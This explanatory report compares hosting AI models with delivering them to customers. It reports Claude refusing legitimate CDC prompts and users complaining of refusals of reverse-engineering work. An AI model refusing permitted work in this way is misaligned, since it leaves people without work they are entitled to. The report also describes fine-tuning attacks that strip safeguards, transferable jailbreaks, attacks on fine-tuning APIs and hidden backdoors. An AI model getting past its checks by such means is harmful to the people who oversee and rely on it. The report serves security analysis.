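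O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defences added after training. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 can usually run more. They think the main limit on attackers may be a lack of good teaching material. The collection they used, together with its exam questions, had cost its makers over $200,000, far more than the computing.

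The researchers found a simple way around this defence, which was to give a filtered model a passage containing the answer. The model then answered well. Circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to combine many sources.

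OpenAI had less success with filtering. It cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did no worse on biology tests than o4-mini, whose data had not been filtered this way. Casper and colleagues infer from the two results that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it. The evidence is also limited to one subject and to small models taking multiple-choice tests. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

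Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, several of which matter to a vendor deciding whether to deliver one. Nobody knows how to filter out knowledge of hacking without also losing knowledge that defenders need. Researchers have not agreed on which attacks a model should withstand before release, and a defence that stops one kind of tampering may fail against another. It is unclear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier. For now, a vendor should assume that a determined holder can remove a model's refusals, and assess what the model could do without them.

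### When an attack works on other copies

A customer who fine-tunes a model changes only its own copy, but anyone can take an input that defeats the model's safeguards and send it to another model.

If two customers' models have identical weights, an attack input that works on one should work on the other, although small differences in settings and random word selection can affect the result. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) proves a more general result for a simplified model. The model is f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w turns that representation into an output. A second model can have different internals, Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x). The two models therefore give the same output for every input, so an altered input harms both equally.

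Changes to the internals do not carry over in this way. Adding δ to the representation shifts the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which usually differ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the change that most damages the first model, its effect on the second is on average about √(2/πH) as large, and is as likely to help as to harm. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect is about 1.2 per cent as large.

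An attack found on one model can also work on another that is not identical, and experiments suggest this happens more often when the two are related. Gupta and colleagues searched for text that defeated two vision-language models (which accept pictures as well as text) and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with some sign that they were higher on models built from the same language model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that attack prompts found on a base model worked much better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts found on unrelated models did. A customer's private fine-tuning therefore does not hide weaknesses inherited from the base model.

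In 2023, researchers used a gradient-guided method on open models to find text that also bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's models. That method is now much less effective. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts found with it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer method succeeded 64.0 and 71.3 per cent of the time on the same two models.

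Other recent results are lower. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attack images made with a small open model. GPT-5 complied with 26 per cent of harmful requests when they came with the image and 24 per cent without it. The image reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 30 to 20 per cent. In *JailBound* (2026), attack prompts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model transferred least to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, somewhat better to Gemini and best to several open model families.

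These results don't show that a vendor can safely give customers the same model it hosts, because all of the tests took inputs found on a small open model and tried them on an unrelated and usually much larger one. An attacker with a customer's copy would search on the same weights that the hosted service uses, and by Gupta and colleagues' argument the input should work on those weights every time. The attacker could practise in private and send the host only the finished attempt. The host's filters could still block it, and the attacker could not practise against them without a copy of those too. None of these papers measures how often such an attack would succeed.

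### Fine-tuning a hosted model

Customers can fine-tune many hosted models too. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that its fine-tuning method entirely removed the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. An attack on GPT-4o in *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) cost about $85 in fees. The altered model complied with 57 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with about 4 per cent when GPT-4o was instead trained on openly harmful examples.

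The low figure suggests that the host's checks have some effect. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects an entire fine-tuning job if it flags a single example as harmful, and that its filters blocked the paper's early attempts. But checking each item separately can miss an attack spread across many harmless-looking ones, as *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) demonstrates on OpenAI's models. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past four layers of defence: screening the training data, adding safety examples, testing the finished model and filtering its answers.

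The objection is therefore correct about what customers can do, at least on the models tested, which are no longer the newest. But it overlooks the host's ability to respond. The host has the training data and the altered model on its own machines, so it can delete the model, close the account and improve its screening for every customer at once. OpenAI paid the researchers a reward for reporting the $85 attack. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning require central control of the process. Once a customer has the weights, the vendor can rely only on the defences it trained into the model beforehand.

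### Customers, downloaders and intruders

White-box access benefits honest buyers. When a hosted model refuses a request, the customer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. A customer with the weights can try to train the refusal away and then test whether the model can do the task. O'Brien and colleagues say that if varied tampering fails to recover an ability, that is strong evidence the model lacks it. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. A vendor could let auditors do this work on the vendor's premises without giving every buyer a copy, but that would not help a bank that wants to fine-tune a model on confidential code without showing the code to anyone.

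A bank that fine-tunes a model may weaken its safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. For both figures, the researchers picked the worst of their 40 configurations, so an ordinary customer would probably see a smaller change.

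Defences that fail against an attacker may still help here. A defence called Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a mild attack with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. A customer that relies on the model to refuse certain requests should also repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning.

A bank that has signed a contract is identifiable, regulated and has a business to lose, so it has little reason to spend money on making its coding assistant explain weapons. The tests above assume an attacker who will try everything, which describes an anonymous downloader better than it describes the bank. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child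 sexual abuse material.

Huang and colleagues argue for these reasons that closed models should be put on customers' premises, with access restricted to authorised users, as a compromise between hosting and public release. Their experiments measure how well an attacker can imitate the model, so they do not show how much misuse the restriction prevents. The benefit also ends if somebody leaks the model file to anonymous downloaders, as happened with Miqu.

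An intruder could also change the bank's copy of the model and leave it in place. When the bank alters the model itself, it knows what it changed and can test the result, but an intruder may want the change to go unnoticed. Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. A coding assistant altered this way could pass the bank's usual tests but write insecure code for one chosen project.

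A hosted service can be sabotaged in the same way, and the change would reach every customer at once. But the vendor has only one model to guard and probably knows it better than any customer does. Customers who host their own copies each have to notice changes to their own file. Checking the vendor's digital signature can reveal whether someone has altered the file since its release. Once the bank fine-tunes the model, that signature no longer matches, so the bank has to sign and guard the new version itself.

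## Monitoring, patching and recall after delivery

Suppose the vendor of the bank's coding assistant discovers that a certain kind of request makes the model write insecure code. If the vendor hosts the model, it can search its logs for affected customers (monitoring), put a corrected version behind the same interface (updating), and withdraw the model if the fault is serious enough (recall). The vendor is less able to do all three once it has delivered the model to the customer. How much it can still do depends mainly on whether the customer's machine has a connection to the vendor.

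### What a vendor can still do

| Power | Hosted service | Self-hosted, connected | Self-hosted, air-gapped | Offline device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can log every request, within its terms | The vendor sees what the customer's software sends back | The vendor sees what the customer chooses to carry out | The vendor sees nothing until the device reconnects |
| Updating | The host changes the version for everyone | The vendor offers a version and the customer installs it | Someone carries the new files across the gap | The owner or a technician has to connect the device |
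| Recall | The host closes the account or withdraws the model | The vendor can refuse to renew a licence, but an administrator may remove the check | The vendor can only set an expiry date before delivery | The same, provided the device keeps reliable time |

A connected machine that the vendor operates in the customer's building is closer to a hosted service, because the vendor can still update or withdraw the model.

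Anthropic cannot directly see how American national-security customers use Claude Gov, the version of Claude it makes for them. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes safeguards on the commercial Claude that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a program that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic's contract forbids certain uses, but the company has no technical means of enforcing the ban.

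Updating a model is also slower than updating ordinary software. According to the court's order, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model in place and must train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the customer then test before approving. A bank that has fine-tuned its copy would have to fine-tune the new model as well. Faults in the inference program or the application are easier to fix because the vendor can send out a small patch.

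Delivery also benefits the buyer, because the model stays as it was when the buyer tested it, whereas a host can change a model behind an interface overnight.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

When a vendor publishes a fix, an attacker can get both the old and new versions of the program and compare them to find what changed, which is usually only a few parts. For example, if the new version rejects requests longer than some limit, the attacker can infer that the old version mishandles long requests and write one that exploits the flaw. The comparison is easiest with readable source code, but reverse engineering makes it possible with compiled programs too.

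Comparing versions to find out what a patch fixed is harder with model weights than with code, since retraining can change billions of numbers at once. But an attacker who holds both versions of a model can send the same requests to each and look for those that only the old one answers. The attacker can then use those requests against any customer still running the old model. When the vendor hosts the model, it can replace the old version everywhere before announcing the change, so outsiders can't compare the two.

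For delivered software, the danger depends on how quickly customers install the fix. Suppose half of the remaining customers do so every 30 days. The share still exposed after t days is then

2^(−t/30).

If a working exploit (an attack that uses the flaw) appears on day 5, about 89 per cent of customers are still exposed. That share falls to 50 per cent by day 30 and 12.5 per cent by day 90. A vendor with 50 customers would have about 45 exposed on day 5 and six on day 90, and the expected number would not fall below one until about day 169.

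The same assumption gives the average time a customer spends exposed after the exploit appears. If half the remaining customers patch every H days and the exploit arrives on day d, the average is (H / ln 2) × 2^(−d/H) days. With H = 30 and d = 5, this is about 39 days. If the exploit arrives on day 1 instead, the average rises only to about 42. If customers patch twice as fast (H = 15) and the exploit arrives on day 5, it drops to about 17. Faster patching therefore reduces average exposure more than a few days' extra secrecy does, though it does little for customers attacked on the first day.

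Evidence on patching suggests that the illustration is too optimistic. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined known flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access equipment at the border of a company's network. Organisations took a median of 32 days to fix them, close to the assumed 30. But they fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws during the year, whereas under the formula almost nobody would still be exposed after a year. Some customers never install the fix, and a vendor cannot install it for them. These figures cover network equipment, and patching rates for inference servers may be higher or lower.

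Attackers often move faster than that. In early 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found 159 more flaws that attackers were using. Attacks on about 28 per cent of them had begun within a day of the flaw's publication.

AI is making exploits cheaper to write. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the public records of 841 software flaws. The agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced working exploits for 428 of them, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. A laboratory exploit may fail against a company that has other defences, but a vendor can no longer count on attackers ignoring a flaw because it is tedious to work out. Models have also become better at this work since the study.

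### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A vendor that can update or recall a model can also interfere with it, so customers have a reason to welcome the loss of these powers. In 2026 the US government accused Anthropic of having this kind of power over the armed forces.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

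Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. He argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto", and that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration of 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or even shut it off.

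Anthropic sued in two courts in March and denied that it could control a model after delivering it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, declared that the company only supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and cannot afterwards "access, alter, or shut down" the copy or see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic repeated the claim to the appeals court in an April filing, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company told the court that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch". It also said that the Pentagon could test each model before using it.

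The government produced no evidence to the contrary. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, dropped the claim about shutting the model off and discussed only the risk in updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". The evidence that Anthropic could not remotely shut off the model in this deployment is therefore strong, although it comes mainly from Anthropic. A cloud company or contractor that runs the servers could presumably still stop them.

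"Veto" can also mean a right under a contract rather than a switch. Michael explained that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" because, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. The department could have ignored this without the model stopping, but it would have been in breach of contract, and Anthropic could have refused to supply the next version.

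Refusals trained into the model give the vendor another kind of influence after delivery. The government cited a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. Still, an agency with no connection to the vendor would have had to wait for a different model or try to remove the refusals itself.

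After the claim about remote access failed, the government argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. This argument is technically stronger, because a customer that wants improvements has to accept new files, any of which could contain a backdoor. The department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model by comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people, but such tests would probably miss a well-hidden trigger.

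The argument applies equally to any supplier of a large model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the department had no articulable reason to expect sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

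On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit reached the opposite result under a different statute, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute.

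The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not apply to the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

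Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to access a deployed model. Telling military customers "we can't touch it once you have it" addresses the fear of a remote kill switch, but the appeals court was concerned with what the vendor puts into the model before delivery.

### The suspension of June 2026

While the courts were considering whether Anthropic could switch off a delivered model, the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the export-control directive on 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

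The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. According to Anthropic, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The company said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It thought the order was based on a misunderstanding, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

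The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The recall worked because Anthropic hosted both models and could withdraw them from everyone after receiving one letter. If 50 customers had held their own copies, Anthropic could only have passed on the order and hoped that all of them obeyed. The government would have had to deal with each customer, including those abroad.

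It is less clear how much the suspension protected the public, because that depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. If Anthropic's account is right, attackers lost little, since they could get the same help elsewhere. But the immediate withdrawal may have prevented serious attacks if the government knew of something worse. Too little is public about the government's reasons to tell which is the case.

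National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that American companies lost service even when there was no question about their staff's nationality. Companies also had to look for less obvious dependencies, such as internal tools, autonomous agents and routing software that automatically sent requests to the suspended models. A bank that had built its coding assistant on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model that evening, whether or not it had tested one.

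The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even when the vendor does not intend sabotage. The June suspension supports this, although the vendor was acting on the government's order and against its own wishes. A foreign bank or ministry has even more reason to worry, because it depends on both the vendor and the vendor's government. Recall benefits the public when the model is dangerous and the decision is sound, but the buyer bears the risk that someone will use the same power for a bad reason or by mistake.

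### US export rules on weights

The United States has also tried to control exports of weights more generally. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. There were exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries. Open weights were exempt because anyone could already download them.

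Companies never had to follow these rules, because in May 2025, two days before most of them were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. Under older restrictions that remain in force, a vendor needs permission to send unpublished software or technology, including model weights, to embargoed countries, or to knowingly supply it for certain weapons programmes.

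The June directive showed that the department can also act against a single model without a general rule. National Law Review describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive also illustrates a "deemed export", in which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's country. An American bank that hosts controlled weights might therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff could work on them.

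Export controls can stop a future delivery and forbid the customer from passing the weights on, but they cannot bring back a file that has already left the country lawfully. Before delivering a model abroad, a vendor therefore has to consider what the recipient, whether a government or a company, might do with it if that recipient later becomes unacceptable.

### Shut-off, expiring licences and forced updates

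A vendor can try to build into the product some of the control it loses on delivery. One way is a licence check, in which the inference program contacts the vendor's server and receives a signed file that allows it to run until a certain date. Without a valid file, the program does not load the model. An air-gapped customer can import the file by hand, and a device can store one with a fixed expiry date.

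These measures work on customers who run the program as supplied. An administrator can alter the program, set the machine's clock back, or run a copy of the weights with different software. Hardware protection can make this harder by withholding the decryption key, but then the product depends on the hardware resisting attack. Expiring licences mainly prevent careless overuse and the continued use of forgotten old versions, which are common problems, but they do little to stop a customer that has decided to keep the model.

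A shorter licence also lets a recall take effect sooner, but it gives the customer less time to find a replacement if the vendor fails or cuts it off. If each licence lasts 30 days and the server renews it only when it runs out, the vendor will wait up to 30 days, and on average 15, for a recall to take effect. The customer has the same number of days to find a replacement. If a supplier had stopped issuing licences for 19 days, about as long as the June suspension, only 11 in 30 such customers would have kept running throughout. A customer that renewed its 30-day licence every day would always have had at least 29 days left, so it would have kept running.

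Forced updates shorten the patch lag, but they let the vendor change software on every customer's machine, and an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems could do the same. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. Mistakes can also do great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A customer that tests updates before installing them is better protected from such failures, but during the tests it remains exposed to the flaw the update fixes.

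The features that would let a vendor recall a dangerous model could now also count against it legally as an American defence supplier. National Law Review's analysis of the appeals ruling warns that the government could treat a software service as a supply chain risk because its vendor can cut off customers who do not pay. A developer that can push updates might be treated the same way, since updates could "manipulate" the program. The court did not decide either situation, and the full court may still narrow the ruling.

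A sensible compromise is to separate security fixes from other changes. The vendor can send urgent fixes for the inference program automatically and leave new models for the customer to test. It can also require two of its staff to approve any release, and send the update to a few customers first. A long notice period before shut-off protects a hospital or bank from suddenly losing the model, but it also gives a malicious customer more time to use it. It is safer not to deliver a model so dangerous that the vendor must be able to stop it within hours.

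### What EU law requires

Because customers may be slow to patch and vendors may neglect old versions, the European Union has begun to regulate what happens after the sale. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. A local connection is enough, so an air gap does not by itself exempt a product.

Since 11 September 2026, under the timetable adopted in 2024, vendors have had to report flaws that attackers are using. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Vendors will then have to deal with flaws for as long as customers can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Security updates must be free, unless a business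 customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product.

Under the act, vendors must turn on automatic security updates by default where these suit the product, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Vendors must normally publish details of a flaw once an update is available, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install it. Even without those details, attackers can still look for the flaw by comparing the old and new files.

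An inference program with a model inside it clearly falls under the act. It is less certain that a bare file of weights does, because the act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. The act does not cover products made exclusively for defence or national security.

The act covers hosted software only when it supports a product. For example, if a phone app needs a model on the maker's servers to perform one of its functions, the act covers that remote processing as part of the app. The act usually doesn't cover a model that customers reach only through a website. NIS2, a separate EU directive, requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents.

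The new Product Liability Directive governs who pays when a defective product harms someone. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health, for damage to private property, and for the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work. The bank could not recover its own business losses under the directive, but a customer harmed by a defect in the bank's software might have a claim.

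A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A host controls every update to its service, so it will find the defence hard to use. The vendor of a self-hosted model may still be able to use it if the customer did not install a fix the vendor offered, because the directive's preamble treats installation by the owner as outside the manufacturer's control. A customer that substantially modifies the product and then puts it into service can itself become liable as a manufacturer. This may apply to a bank that fine-tunes a model and offers the result to the public.

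## Shipping program code, including code written by AI

A vendor can keep a model's weights to itself and still give customers much of its product. The bank's coding assistant may send every request to a hosted model, but its application runs on the programmers' laptops, and anyone with one of the laptops can reverse-engineer it. If the vendor ran the same code on its own server, outsiders could only send it requests and infer how it works from the responses.

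### What each kind of file gives away

A delivered program can contain the product's logic, its system prompt, the addresses of the vendor's internal services, passwords or keys left in by mistake, and unannounced features. It also shows how the vendor's engineers solved their problems. How hard these things are to find depends on the form of the files.

Programmers write source code, with names and comments meant for other people. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which form a binary, or into bytecode, which another program on the customer's machine runs. Vendors often strip a binary, which means removing the names of its functions and variables. JavaScript usually reaches customers as text, but a build tool first minifies it by shortening names and deleting comments and spaces. Debugging files link the finished program to its source code so that engineers can trace errors.

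| What the vendor ships | What a reader gets | What the reader lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The logic, names and comments | Very little |
| Minified JavaScript | The logic as text, tedious but readable | Comments, most meaningful names, the division into files |
| Bytecode | Something close to the source, after conversion with standard tools | Comments and some names |
| Stripped binary | Machine instructions and fixed text | Names, data types and structure, which the reader must infer |
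| Debugging file alongside the program | Original names and line numbers, and sometimes the whole source | Depends on the file |

Text written into a program's source code, such as a system prompt or password, usually stays readable after the program is compiled and stripped. The vendor can encrypt the text, but the program then has to contain or fetch the key. Encrypted model weights have the same problem.

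Companies can easily expose their original code by mistake through source maps, the debugging files for JavaScript. According to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), the common build tools Angular and webpack generate these files by default. If a company leaves them on its website, visitors can read the original code, including any credentials, in their browsers' developer tools. Security scanners often miss this exposure because they check the source before release, or attack the running site without searching its JavaScript for keys. *VibeGuard* (2026) adds that AI assistants will turn on source maps when asked, but will not exclude them from the published package unless asked to.

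A vendor can cancel a leaked key but cannot undo the leak of a prompt or method. If every copy of the program contains the same key, however, cancelling it stops the program for every customer until they update. It is safer to keep shared keys on the vendor's server and give each customer a separate key with limited permissions.

### The Claude Code exposure

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is the best-documented recent case. The model runs on hosted machines, but customers can download the application from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88, which included a source map. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's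 cloud storage containing the full source code, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines.

Anthropic confirmed the leak to Axios (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026) and called it a packaging mistake caused by human error, "not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said staff had done one manual step of the release incorrectly, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Outsiders disagree about which setting produced the source map. InfoQ mentions that Bun, which runs Claude Code, creates source maps unless developers turn them off, while *VibeGuard* blames a compiler option. In either case, a rule excluding such files from the package would have prevented the leak.

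The code showed how Anthropic turns a model into a product. InfoQ lists a 46,000-line engine that manages requests to the model, a system for running several agents in parallel, and about 40 tools, each with its own permission checks. Readers also found unreleased features, such as a background agent called Kairos that tidies its memory while the user is idle. Axios described this as a roadmap for competitors. That may be an overstatement, since Cherny said that most of the company's experiments never reach customers and that he was undecided about Kairos.

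Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, explains that the leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and limits what it may do. The leak did not include the model's weights. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. *VibeGuard* claims that the source maps contained the addresses of internal databases, but none of the news accounts confirms this, and an address alone does not give anyone access to a database.

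It is less clear how much the leak added to what customers already had. Every user had the minified program, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ said the prompts were readable in it. Someone had also extracted code from the official Claude Code package before the leak and removed the login requirement, in a project called OpenAGI. In March 2025 Anthropic asked GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to remove the project. The notice published by GitHub (2025) covered 15 repositories (online code folders), and a separate notice from Anthropic led GitHub to act against another 438. On the form for OpenAGI, Anthropic answered "No" when asked whether it used technical measures to control access to the code.

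The 2026 source map added comments, original names and the file layout, which make a program of this size much easier to understand. This can also help attackers, for example by showing them where the application defends against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. But the defences were already on every customer's machine, so Anthropic could not have relied on keeping them secret.

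Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. GitHub first applied Anthropic's copyright notice to a network of about 8,100 repositories. Business Standard reports that this affected more repositories than Anthropic intended. Anthropic then cut the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. A developer had also used AI to translate the program into Python, and Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, found that this version was still online two weeks later. The takedowns made exact copies harder to find on GitHub, but they could not recover copies people had already downloaded or undo what people had learned from the code.

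### How well AI reads compiled programs

Anthropic leaked readable source. A vendor that ships only a stripped binary gives the reader more work, but AI now does some of it.

A decompiler turns machine instructions back into approximate source code. Traditional decompilers produce accurate but awkward code, full of invented names. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) describes two ways of decompiling with language models. One gives the model the machine instructions, and the other asks it to improve a traditional decompiler's output.

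Researchers often measure the success of decompilation in two ways, which *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) defines. The re-compilation rate is the share of outputs that a compiler accepts. The re-executability rate is the share that also run and give the expected results on a set of tests. Neither proves that the new program matches the old one, because a compiler can accept a wrong program and the tests cover only some inputs. The re-compilation rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed to repair the code. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), which tests five decompilers on 640 binaries, allows a language model up to 50.

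One hobby project used a stricter test called matching decompilation, in which the recovered source counts only if it compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* (gambiconf) reports that an AI pipeline matched 74 per cent of the functions in a benchmark, and about 51 per cent of a Game Boy Advance game from 2001. The author had spent a year building tools for this. Recovering half a program may be enough for someone who wants to understand one licence check, though it is much less useful for selling a copy.

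Published benchmarks may overstate how well models decompile real programs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* notes that most tests use small, self-contained programs without the custom data structures found in large projects. *Decaf* (2026) found that its model did better on stripped programs than on unstripped ones, which contain more information. The paper suggests that models may rely on a function's name instead of working out what the function does. For example, if a function is called "sort_list", a model may write an ordinary sorting routine and miss an unusual step in the original.

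Vendors often obfuscate their code, making it deliberately confusing without changing what it does. They might add false branches, scramble text or break a simple calculation into many steps. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), models trained to reason step by step coped even with severe obfuscation, and reasoning ability and specialist knowledge mattered more than model size. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) tested seven models on completing or translating code protected by five obfuscation methods. Results depended more on the model than on the obfuscation method. Having the same model clean up the code first fixed some failures but caused many attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, especially with weaker models.

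These results suggest that obfuscation becomes less effective after delivery, because the models available to read the code improve and the vendor cannot strengthen copies it has already shipped. Obfuscation can still delay a casual reader or protect something with a short commercial life, but it is a poor way to hide a password.

Reverse-engineering tools are also becoming easier to use. *REA* (morluto) gives AI agents a single connection to such tools for binaries and running applications. In October 2026, users complained that Claude had begun refusing reverse-engineering work, including some tasks with REA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, found similar complaints from game developers on GitHub but no announcement from Anthropic.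 If Anthropic has introduced such a rule, it will inconvenience some honest customers, while anyone determined to reverse-engineer a program can switch to an open-weight model.

### What the methods are worth

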